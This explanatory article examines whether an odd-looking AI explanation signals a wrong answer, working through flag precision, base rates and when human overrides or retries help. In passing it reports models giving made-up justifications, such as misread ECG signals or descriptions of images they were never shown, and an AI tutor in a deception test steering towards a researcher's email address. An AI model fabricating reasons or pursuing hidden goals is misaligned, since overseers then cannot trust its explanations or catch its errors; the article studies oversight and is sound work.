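# Does an implausible AI explanation mean the answer is wrong?

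## What it means for an explanation to look wrong

Many AI systems give an explanation with their answers, which here means anything presented as the reason for the answer. Examples include a sentence beside a diagnosis, a coloured patch on a scan, and a page of working before the solution to a problem. People who oversee these systems read the explanations partly to catch mistakes, and when one looks odd, they have to decide whether it is evidence against the answer.

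A physician might ask an AI model to read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The model reports left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. The diagnosis is believable because the patient has had high blood pressure for years, but the model's written explanation cites unusually tall waves in a part of the recording where the physician sees waves of ordinary height. She then has to decide whether to accept the diagnosis.

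The patient is fictional, but *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (2026) found the same pattern in Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, which often gave the correct diagnosis together with an incorrect reading of the signal. The paper interprets this as the model predicting the label first and then making up a justification to fit, and points out that the model's text states the diagnosis before the reasons. That order is weak evidence by itself, since many human reports also start with the conclusion. Either way, the physician will throw away correct diagnoses if she rejects every one that comes with a misread signal, but she may lose her only warning of a wrong diagnosis if she ignores the misreadings.

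A user flags an explanation when she marks it as looking wrong. She overrides the AI when she replaces or rejects its answer. Running the model again or asking a colleague for a second review is a milder response to a flag than an override.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to disregard or override their output. These systems include software that filters job applications, which Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examine in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Even with the legal power to override,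 overseers need some way of telling which outputs to override. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make the same point about oversight in general in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where they write that its success at catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer is capable of detecting them.

### Rationales, attributions and chains of thought

A rationale is a short written justification given with an answer, such as the sentence about tall waves. A hiring tool might rank a candidate low with the rationale that she has no management experience, when her CV lists six years of it.

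An attribution is a score or highlight that shows which parts of the input most influenced the output. In one scenario that Gaube and colleagues describe, an AI tool examines CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist would find it odd if the tool gave a high probability but highlighted only a printed label in the corner of the image.

A chain of thought, or trace, is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of artificial school-mathematics problems. Each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. How many organs does a salt marsh have? Arithmetic in these problems wraps around at 23,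 as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. A correct trace first calculates that the marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands. It then adds the glands and ilea to get 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and multiplies by the number of manatees to get 21 × 16 = 14 organs in the marsh.

A reader who has not heard about the rule of 23 will flag "21 + 18 = 16" at once. The step is right.

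### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The reader who flags that sum is reacting to its plausibility, or how reasonable an explanation seems to the person or model judging it. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) formally define plausibility as the similarity between the AI's explanation and a human explanation of the same case. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Researchers measure it by asking people to rate explanations or by computing, for instance, how much the region the AI highlights overlaps with the region an expert outlined.

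Plausibility therefore depends on who is looking. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader where a doctor would notice flawed reasoning or invented content. In the ECG study, physicians often reached the same diagnosis by different criteria, so an explanation can look strange to one of them merely because she would have reasoned differently. Experts can also be wrong about the facts. In 17% of the signal-reading failures the study analysed, the computer code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong.

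Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Judging it requires comparing the explanation with how the model works, not with a human's view of the case. The highlight on the printed label may be entirely faithful, since the model may have relied on the label because scans from the emergency department carry a distinctive one and emergency patients have more bleeds. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an explanation can faithfully describe the reasoning behind a model's error, and that a convincing explanation can leave out the factors that influenced the model.

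Trace validity, which applies only to chains of thought, is whether the written steps correctly derive the answer, regardless of what the model computed internally. Puduppully and colleagues can check it with a program because their problem generator records which quantities each step needs. The program verifies that the trace defines every name before using it, that each step uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question. Suppose the manatee trace adds the 18 ilea to the 21 manatees in the marsh instead of the 21 salivary glands. Every number stays the same, including the final answer of 14, but the step is invalid because it counts manatees as organs. A reader who checks only the sums will miss this error. The program, however, doesn't check which operation combines the inputs, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong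 answer.

An invalid trace does not prove that the model's internal computation was bad. Puduppully and colleagues state that the model may have done useful reasoning internally and that their experiments do not measure faithfulness.

Correctness is a property of the answer alone. It depends on whether the marsh has 14 organs, or whether the patient has a thickened ventricle.

### Right and wrong answers, good and bad reasons

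An explanation can be plausible or implausible, and its answer can be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. An overseer who judges the answer by how plausible the explanation seems will be correct in two of them, when a plausible explanation comes with a right answer and when an implausible one comes with a wrong answer.

An implausible reason can also come with a right answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) picked 175 multiple-choice medical questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the accompanying image, then removed the images. OpenAI's GPT-5 still chose the right option 37.7% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The researchers suspect that it relied on learned associations or had memorised questions. If a model describes an image it wasn't given, the description is invented, and at GPT-5's rate it would accompany a correct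 answer more than a third of the time.

The remaining combination is a plausible reason with a wrong answer, which Jin and colleagues call a misleading explanation. Gu and colleagues also found medically sound explanations for wrong answers. An overseer who relies on odd reasons to spot errors gets no warning in these cases.

Jin and colleagues point to an asymmetry between these two combinations. In deductive logic, an argument is valid if true premises guarantee a true conclusion, so a wrong conclusion from a valid argument means that some premise was false. But a false premise can still lead to a true conclusion. For example, "all fish are mammals" and "whales are fish" together imply that whales are mammals. Even for a perfectly logical reasoner, then, a bad reason would not prove the answer wrong. The argument carries over only loosely to medical and hiring decisions, because most of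 them are not deductions and a plausible premise may be false. Still, it shows that a wrong reason is at most probabilistic evidence of a wrong answer.

### The inference and what it assumes

The inference in question is that an answer is probably wrong, or at least more likely to be wrong than it seemed before, because its explanation looks wrong. Jin and colleagues, who mainly criticize choosing explanation methods for their plausibility, identify two assumptions that people bring to explanations from ordinary life. The first is that an explanation reflects the decision process, meaning the grounds or evidence that the explainer really used. The second is that the quality of the explanation indicates the quality of the decision.

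With a human colleague, it is sensible to assume by default that an explanation describes how she reached her answer, and that a poor explanation makes the answer less trustworthy. A radiologist who points to a bright patch and calls it a bleed has normally looked at that patch. The same training helps her find the right patch and make the right diagnosis, so a muddled reason casts some doubt on her diagnosis. People do sometimes misreport why they decided something, but a colleague can question her, and over the years will have learned how strongly a muddled reason from her suggests a wrong diagnosis.

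None of this is automatic with a machine. A separate algorithm often computes an attribution after the model has made its prediction, and that algorithm can fail even when the prediction is correct. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, so their written rationales are unlikely to come from introspection. Chains of thought raise a further doubt because of how developers train the models. Puduppully and colleagues report that in prominent published recipes, the reward depends on the final answer and sometimes the format, but not on the content of the chain of thought. Such training encourages whatever text helps the model reach correct answers, even if that text is not a sound derivation.

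These assumptions need evidence, and the evidence sometimes supports them. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on their diagnoses and their clinical reasoning, across 3,033 combinations of case and model. The Spearman correlation between the two scores, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores never differed by three points or more. This is a much stronger link than the ECG study would suggest. The scoring method may explain part of it, because reasoning had to closely match an expert panel's to earn a high mark, and reasoning that argues for the wrong disease is unlikely to do that. A physician on the ward can't check a model's reasoning this way, because there is no panel's reasoning to compare it with.

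Jin and colleagues treat faithfulness as a precondition for the link between good explanations and good decisions. An overseer who only wants a warning sign needs less than that. She needs wrong answers to be reliably more common when the explanation looks wrong to her, which she can check by counting. Suppose that difficult cases make a model err more often and also write more confused rationales. A confused rationale would then be evidence of an error even if it were entirely made up.

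### Counting flags and errors

Suppose the physician reviews 100 of the model's diagnoses, flags those whose explanations look wrong to her, and later learns which diagnoses were correct. The numbers are made up.

| | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks wrong (flag) | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Explanation looks fine (no flag) | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

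The 8 wrong answers without a flag are the ones with misleading explanations. The logical standard above would eliminate these cases but leave the 16 correct answers with a flag unchanged.

The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong, here 20%. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that are flagged (12 of 20, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that are flagged (16 of 80, or 20%). If sensitivity and the false-alarm rate were equal, a flagged answer would be no more likely to be wrong than any other.

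A flag multiplies the odds of error by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, or 60% / 20% = 3. Before the physician looks at the explanation, the odds that a diagnosis is wrong are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. After a flag, they are 3 to 4.

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, which here is 12 of 28, or 43%. This figure is the most relevant to the patient in front of her. The flag has tripled the odds of an error, but the diagnosis is still more likely to be right than wrong.

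An overseer may also have degrees of suspicion. Suppose the physician rates each explanation from 0 (nothing odd) to 10. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC also works for yes-or-no flags. In the table, only the wrong answer is flagged in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of pairs, and both or neither are flagged in another 44%, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

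The AUROC covers all possible cutoff scores. A physician who has to accept or reject a diagnosis must choose one cutoff for flagging it as suspect, and if she lowers the cutoff to catch more wrong diagnoses, she will usually flag more correct ones too.

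## How often a flagged answer is wrong

When the physician flagged a diagnosis, it was wrong 43% of the time. That figure depended on how well she judged explanations and how often the model erred. Suppose another overseer flags 50% of wrong answers (her sensitivity) and 10% of correct ones (her false-alarm rate). Her likelihood ratio is 5, better than the physician's 3. If she reviews 10,000 answers from a model that is wrong 5% of the time, she flags 250 of the 500 wrong answers and 950 of the 9,500 correct ones. Only 250 of her 1,200 flags are on wrong answers, so her precision is about 21%.

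The total number of answers cancels out of this calculation, which leaves a general formula:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence. The top line is the share of all answers that are wrong and flagged, and the bottom line is the share that are flagged at all. The rule already applied to the physician's flags gives the same result and is easier to use in one's head:

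odds of error after a flag = odds of error before it × likelihood ratio

In the example, odds of 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19, become 5 to 19, which again gives a probability of 5 / (5 + 19), or 21%.

The table applies the same overseer's habits to 10,000 answers at four base rates.

| Base rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Odds of error, before and after a flag | Precision | Share wrong among unflagged answers |
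|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 of 2,000 | 800 of 8,000 | 1:4, then 5:4 | 56% | 12% |
| 5% | 250 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 1:19, then 5:19 | 21% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 50 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 1:99, then 5:99 | 4.8% | 0.56% |
| 0.1% | 5 of 10 | 999 of 9,990 | 1:999, then 5:999 | 0.5% | 0.06% |

### Better models and false alarms

The rows could also describe one model that improves over several years. When the model is wrong 20% of the time, a flagged answer is more likely wrong than right. By the time it is wrong 1% of the time, the overseer raises about 20 false alarms for every error she catches. She judges explanations as well as before, but the model now makes fewer errors for her to catch and gives slightly more correct answers that she could flag by mistake.

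Catching more errors would not help her much. If she flagged every wrong answer at the 1% base rate and kept her false-alarm rate at 10%, her precision would still be only 9%. To get back to 56% while catching half the errors, she would have to cut her false-alarm rate to 0.4%. The rate might fall part of the way without any effort from her if the better model also writes better explanations for its correct answers. It could also rise if the model starts solving problems by methods she doesn't recognise.

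Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of an attack. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attacks, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the software detected every attack, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%, even with every attack detected. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor, and expected that a security officer who received so many would soon ignore them all. The attack rate was an assumption, and AI answers are usually wrong far more often than 2 times in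 100,000, so an overseer can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate than Axelsson's security officer.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI tools that look for invented references in papers, and calculated their precision (the share of flags that are right) if 2% of references were invented. About 16% of the best independent tool's flags would be right. The tools that flagged the most references caught at least 87% of the invented ones, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags would be right. Raising the share of invented references from 1% to 5% raised every tool's precision but barely changed the ranking of the tools, because the ranking depends on the likelihood ratio.

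### What a missing flag means

An explanation that looks fine is also evidence that the answer is correct. It multiplies the odds of error by the share of wrong answers that go unflagged divided by the share of correct answers that go unflagged. For this overseer, that is 50% / 90%, or 0.56. At a base rate of 20%, an unflagged answer therefore has a 12% chance of being wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but she has still missed 1,000 wrong answers because their explanations were plausible.

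At a base rate of 1%, only 0.56% of unflagged answers are wrong, even though the overseer still misses half of the errors, as she does in every row of the table. The rate is low almost entirely because 99% of the model's answers were correct before she read anything. Axelsson noted the same effect in intrusion detection, where attacks are so rare that the absence of an alarm is almost always right, however poor the detector. A low error rate among the answers an overseer lets through is therefore weak evidence that she can spot errors.

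### Base-rate neglect

People often skip the first half of this calculation, the odds before the evidence, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 primary-care practitioners in the United States about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, got the same median answer from 414 family physicians in Istanbul.

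It is less clear how far such puzzles reflect ordinary practice. *Bayesian reasoning in residents’ preliminary diagnoses* points out that most of the experiments behind the debate resemble algebra word problems, and that researchers have long disagreed about when people use base rates. But Morgan and colleagues also asked practitioners about realistic patients, and the estimates were again too high. For a man with foul-smelling urine but no other urinary symptoms, practitioners put the chance of a urinary tract infection at 20% before testing and 80% after a positive culture, while the evidence supported at most 1% before and about 8% after. They gave the test itself the right weight, since their answers implied a median likelihood ratio of 9, the same as in the literature, but they started from too high a probability. An overseer could likewise judge correctly how much an odd explanation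 matters and still override too often, because she believes the AI is wrong more often than it is.

People correct this only slowly with experience. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave laboratory participants a base rate of 15% and a signal that was 80% accurate, which makes the correct probability after a positive signal 41%. The average estimate was 64% in the first round and still 54% after 200 rounds, each followed by the true outcome. In another version, the experimenters added a running table of how often each outcome had followed each signal, and the average fell to 44%. This suggests that an overseer would learn more from a written tally of flags and errors than from remembering the same cases one at a time.

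### The base rate of the overseer's own cases

The error rate in the formula should be the rate among the answers the overseer reviews. This may be far from the developer's published rate, since someone may have filtered the cases before they reach her. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and an automatic check removes 150 of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones. The overseer then sees 850 answers, of which 50, or 5.9%, are wrong. If her sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay at 50% and 10%, the filter reduces her precision from 56% to 24%. A system that sends her only the cases it is unsure about would raise her precision.

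Error rates can also differ greatly within one job. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked AI translations from Pali, a classical language of Buddhist scripture, by their risk of error, and had a panel of language models label the mistakes. The panel found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 riskiest items and 1.8% of a sample from the lowest-risk group. The estimated rate for the whole collection was 2.9%. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 5 would have a precision of 66% among the riskiest items, 8% among the safest and 13% overall. The study's sample deliberately included extra high-risk translations, so its error rate was 6.9%. Testing the flag on that sample would give a precision of 27%, about twice its precision on the whole collection.

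*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a larger mistake of the same kind. One detector had an average precision of about 95% on two datasets in which most or all items were genuine cases. On a third dataset, where 10.5% were genuine, its precision was 18%. The formula above, with the right base rate, predicted this result to within one percentage point.

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate can also change between settings. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes how this happens in medicine. A test developed on a high-risk population typically catches a smaller share of cases in a low-risk one, but also raises fewer false alarms. The table's fixed 50% and 10% are therefore a simplification, and an overseer needs to estimate all three rates from her own cases, as a later section explains.

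### What a flag adds to what is already known

An overseer often knows something about the risk of error before she reads the explanation. She may recognise that the question is hard, or the model's answer may come with a low confidence estimate. If odd explanations occur mainly in such cases, she may learn nothing new from a flag.

In an invented example, a model answers 200 hard questions and 800 easy ones. It gets 40% of the hard ones and 2.5% of the easy ones wrong. Its explanations look odd for half of the hard questions and 5% of the easy ones, and these rates are the same for right and wrong answers.

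| Questions | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Share wrong before a flag | Share wrong after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 of 80 | 60 of 120 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Easy | 1 of 20 | 39 of 780 | 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All | 41 of 100 | 99 of 900 | 3.7 | 10% | 29% |

Over all 1,000 answers the flag looks useful, because it nearly triples the chance of an error. Once the overseer knows whether a question is hard, it adds nothing. If she starts from the 40% error rate for hard questions and then applies the overall likelihood ratio of 3.7, she counts the difficulty twice and arrives at 71%, when the true figure is still 40%. She has to use the likelihood ratio among questions of similar difficulty, or among answers with similar stated confidence:

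odds of error after a flag, within a group = odds of error in that group × likelihood ratio in that group

The flag would still help someone who can't tell hard questions from easy ones, because a flagged question is probably hard. That could be a good reason to ask an expert, but not to run the same model again, since its new answer to a hard question would also have a 40% chance of being wrong.

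Researchers have found this problem with other signs of AI failure, such as the behaviour of coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks in many steps). *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same score. In the paper's full data, such a predictor reached 0.945 overall without using any information from the attempt it was scoring. Predictors that used the early steps of an attempt reached only 0.50 to 0.55 at separating failures from successes by the same model on the same task.

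Classifiers can predict fairly well from the question alone whether an answer will be wrong. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using only a much smaller model's encoding of the question. The classifiers' AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. A warning sign with an AUROC of 0.80 on a mixture of questions might therefore reflect little more than the kind of question.

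Several signs lose most of their apparent value when researchers compare answers to the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a score based on the model's certainty about each successive word had an AUROC of 0.80 overall and 0.58 within questions. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal state after the first few words of its reasoning, and the reconstruction's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) instead added predictors of coding-agent failure to what was already known about the task's difficulty and the model's ability, and the overall AUROC barely changed in all 18 configurations.

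Other results show that a sign can carry information beyond difficulty. Bulut found a clear signal in three of the 22 problems that had enough failures to study. In one dataset that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two steps to 0.65 after twenty, but in another it stayed at chance. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared 73 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. A classifier that read the model's internal states before the model answered reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these pairs. Difficulty could not have helped the classifier, because both answers in a pair were to the same question.

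## When acting on a flag improves the result

The odds of an error tripled when the physician flagged a diagnosis, but most of the diagnoses she flagged were right. If she replaces a flagged diagnosis with her own, she may correct an error or change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Whether she should act depends on how often each happens.

Let R (for repair) be the probability that acting on a wrong answer makes it right, and D (for damage) the probability that acting on a right answer makes it wrong. Suppose an overseer acts on N flagged answers with precision p, so that a share p of them are wrong. She repairs N × p × R answers and damages N × (1 − p) × D. The number of correct answers changes by

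change = N × (p × R − (1 − p) × D)

This is positive only when

p > D / (R + D)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. It depends on how the overseer responds to a flag, so the same flag can justify one response and not another. Equivalently, the odds of error after a flag must be greater than D / R.

### Retrying the model

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derived this rule for retries. The paper measured both rates for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model Meta released in 2023, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The model solved 367 of the 1,319 test questions on its first attempt. A detector with an AUROC of 0.74 then examined the written working, without access to the correct answers, and flagged 540 attempts for a retry.

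Of these 540 answers, 473 were wrong, so the detector's precision was 87.6%. Retrying corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers (R = 12.3%) but made 50 of the 67 correct ones wrong (D = 74.6%). At those rates, the break-even precision is 85.9%, less than two points below the detector's. The net gain of 8 correct answers raised the model's accuracy from 27.8% to 28.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

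A better detector would not have helped much. Hegde estimated that a perfect one, with the same budget of 540 retries, would add about 66 correct answers, or 5 percentage points. No correct answers would be retried and broken, but retries would still repair only about one in eight wrong answers. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would add just as many correct answers. The estimate for a perfect detector assumes that the errors the existing one misses are as easy to repair as those it catches, which Hegde acknowledges may be false.

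The repair rate was low because the failed attempts usually contained no correct work to build on. Hegde estimates that at most 16% of them had a correct beginning before the first false equation. In the other cases the model had to start again on a question it had just failed. Hegde then chose worked examples to suit the type of failure, but this raised the repair rate on the training questions only from 15.1% to 18.5%. Comparing the two attempts and choosing one, instead of always taking the second, brought the best test result to 382 correct answers, which was still not a statistically significant improvement.

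Detection helped avoid harm from retrying answers. On a separate set of 400 questions, retrying the flagged answers raised accuracy by 4.8 points, while retrying the same number of randomly chosen answers lowered it by 2.7 points. Hegde treats this as only supporting evidence, partly because the same questions were also used in setting up the detector.

The rule applies to any model, but these values of R and D come from a model that was wrong 72% of the time. A model that nearly always solves a kind of problem will rarely change a correct answer to a wrong one when it tries again. If a retry corrected 30% of wrong answers and made 4% of correct ones wrong, the break-even precision would be only 12%. An overseer can estimate both rates by rerunning the model on questions whose answers she knows.

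### Replacing the AI's answer with a human's

Suppose an overseer overrides the AI with an answer of her own, which is right with probability h whether or not the AI is right. Then she repairs a wrong answer with probability h and damages a correct one with probability 1 − h, which gives

D / (R + D) = (1 − h) / (h + 1 − h) = 1 − h

Her precision must therefore exceed 1 − h, which means that overriding helps when she is more accurate than the AI on the flagged answers. The physician's precision was 43%, so overriding would help if she were right more than 57% of the time on those cases. The overseer in the previous section had a precision of 21% when the model was wrong 5% of the time, so she would have to be right more than 79% of the time. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, she would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

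Jin and colleagues reach the same condition by asking when a human and an AI together can be more accurate than either alone. Let m be the AI's accuracy and h the human's. The human accepts some of the AI's answers and replaces the rest with her own.

Their first theorem covers explanations whose plausibility is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. The human then accepts the same share f of right answers and of wrong ones, and the team's accuracy is

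f × m + (1 − f) × h

The team's accuracy is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy, m, and the human's, h, so it can't be higher than both. If the AI is 90% accurate, the human is 80% accurate, and she accepts 70% of its answers, the team is right 87% of the time. Her sensitivity equals her false-alarm rate, so the precision of her flags is the base rate of AI errors, 1 − m. That exceeds 1 − h only if she is more accurate than the AI, and in that case she would do even better by answering everything herself.

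In the second theorem, the human accepts a share a of the AI's correct answers and a different share b of its wrong ones. The team is right when she accepts a correct answer, and also when she rejects an answer and her own is right. Its accuracy is

t = m × a + h × (1 − m × a − (1 − m) × b)

where the bracket is the share of all answers that she rejects. Subtracting m gives the team's advantage over the AI alone:

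t − m = h × (1 − m) × (1 − b) − (1 − h) × m × (1 − a)

Since 1 − b is her sensitivity and 1 − a is her false-alarm rate, the first term is the share of answers she repairs and the second is the share she damages. The team beats the AI when the first is larger, or

[(1 − m) × sensitivity] / [m × false-alarm rate] > (1 − h) / h

The left side is the odds that a flagged answer is wrong, so this is again the condition that precision must exceed 1 − h. Jin and colleagues write it in terms of the shares she accepts. For an AI that is more accurate than the human, their condition is

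a > [h(1 − m) / (m(1 − h))] × b + (m − h) / (m(1 − h))

If the human is at least as accurate as the AI, beating the human is the harder task. The condition then loses its last term and requires the answers she accepts to be right more often than her own would be. In both cases, she must accept a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, but that alone is not enough.

The next table shows how the condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. The overseer is right 80% of the time and flags half of the AI's errors. The second column gives the false-alarm rate below which her overrides help. The last three columns show the results over 10,000 answers if her false-alarm rate is 10%.

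| AI accuracy | False alarms must stay below | Answers repaired | Answers damaged | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 800 | 160 | +640 |
| 90% | 22% | 400 | 180 | +220 |
| 95% | 11% | 200 | 190 | +10 |
| 99% | 2% | 40 | 198 | −158 |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 4 | 200 | −196 |

With the 90% accurate AI, her overrides raise accuracy to 92.2%, even though she is worse at the task than the AI. With the 99% accurate AI, the same habits lower accuracy to 97.4%. An expert who was right 95% of the time could have a false-alarm rate of almost 10% with that AI before overriding lowered accuracy, so the limit depends on the person's accuracy as well as the AI's.

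### When people and AI fail on the same cases

These calculations assume that the overseer is as accurate where the AI is wrong as where it is right. That is doubtful, because a blurred scan or an ambiguous question may mislead both. Suppose the AI is 90% accurate and she is still right 80% of the time overall. If she is right on 85% of the cases the AI gets right but only 35% of those it gets wrong, then R is 35%, D is 15%, and the break-even precision rises from 20% to 30%. If she flags half of the errors, her false-alarm rate must stay below 13% instead of 22%.

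Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected the data needed to check the assumption. They gave questions on factual knowledge, reasoning, long documents and detecting deceptive AI behaviour to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 400 people recruited online. They then examined questions on which the model had reported low confidence. The test portion contained 122 of these questions, and the model got 46 right and 76 wrong.

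People working without the model's answers were right 43.5% of the time on questions the model got right and 19.3% of the time on questions it got wrong. The rule's R was therefore 19.3% and its D was 56.5%, which gives a break-even precision of 74.5%. Only 62% of the model's answers to these questions were wrong, so replacing all of them with human answers would have lowered accuracy from 37.7% to 28.4%.

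The threshold was this high mainly because these people were right only 28.4% of the time on average. It would have been 71.6% even if their accuracy had not depended on whether the model was right. But using their overall accuracy would have overestimated how many errors they could correct. The participants were not experts, and the researchers let them use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely only on AI. That may have made some of their mistakes resemble the model's.

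In another condition, participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose to 60.9% on the questions the model had got right, but only to 24.6% on those it had got wrong, an increase that was not statistically significant. The break-even precision fell to 61.4%, just under the share of wrong answers, and participants scored 38.3% overall, slightly above the model's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the participants' improvement came from losing fewer of the model's correct answers. Where the model was wrong, they still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

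People and AI can also fail on different cases. In one of the deception tasks, which used transcripts of an AI tutor that might be pursuing a hidden goal, Xu and colleagues found that people caught tutors steering the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, which the model missed, while the model caught technical threats, such as suspicious links, that people missed. If an overseer knows about such a difference, her flags on social manipulation would justify an override at a lower precision than her flags on suspicious links. She should therefore estimate R and D from the kind of case she is flagging, since her average accuracy can mislead her in either direction.

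### Unequal costs and limited time

So far, each repaired answer has counted as much as each damaged one. If a repair is worth B and damage costs C, acting helps when

p > (D × C) / (R × B + D × C)

The values of B and C can depend on the AI's answer. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time and a missed bleed is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. If the AI's answer is "no bleed", overriding it can correct a missed bleed (B = 10) or create a false alarm (C = 1), so the break-even precision is 0.2 / (8 + 0.2), or about 2.4%. If the answer is "bleed", overriding it can remove a false alarm (B = 1) or create a missed bleed (C = 10), so the break-even precision is 2 / (0.8 + 2), or about 71%. An equally strange highlight could therefore justify overruling "no bleed" but not "bleed".

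Checking flagged answers also takes time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles who check debt-collection cases in which the defendant usually hasn't responded. They receive up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although the files average 55 pages and the law students who checked cases for the researchers took 14 minutes per case. At four minutes each, 30,000 cases take 2,000 hours. If 10% of cases had an odd AI explanation and staff checked each of those for a further 14 minutes, they would need another 700 hours.

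To include time, an overseer can subtract its cost from the expected gain:

expected gain from acting = p × R × B − (1 − p) × D × C − cost of the time

If she has more flags than she can handle, she should start with those that offer the largest gain per minute, which are not necessarily the ones with the strangest explanations. A slightly odd explanation may deserve her attention before an absurd one if she can check the first answer in seconds and nobody in the office can verify the second.

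### Choosing between an override, a retry and a second review

In a second review, unlike an override, the reviewer can examine the case and keep the AI's answer. Suppose reviewers change an answer only when they find clear evidence against it. They might correct half of the wrong answers they review and make 2% of the correct ones wrong. The table compares this invented example with the other responses.

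| Response to a flag | R | D | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, as measured by Hegde | 12.3% | 74.6% | 85.9% |
| Answer from an unassisted person, from Xu and colleagues' low-confidence questions | 19.3% | 56.5% | 74.5% |
| Answer from a person who saw two AI answers with explanations, same questions | 24.6% | 39.1% | 61.4% |
| Override by someone who is right 80% of the time (invented) | 80% | 20% | 20% |
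| Second review that requires clear evidence (invented) | 50% | 2% | 3.8% |

The measured rows come from questions that were hard for the model or people involved, so they don't show that retries are generally worse than overrides. A retry takes little human time, but the same model may repeat its mistake. An override is quick if the overseer already has an answer in mind, but when the flag is a false alarm, she may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A careful second review does the least damage but usually takes the longest.

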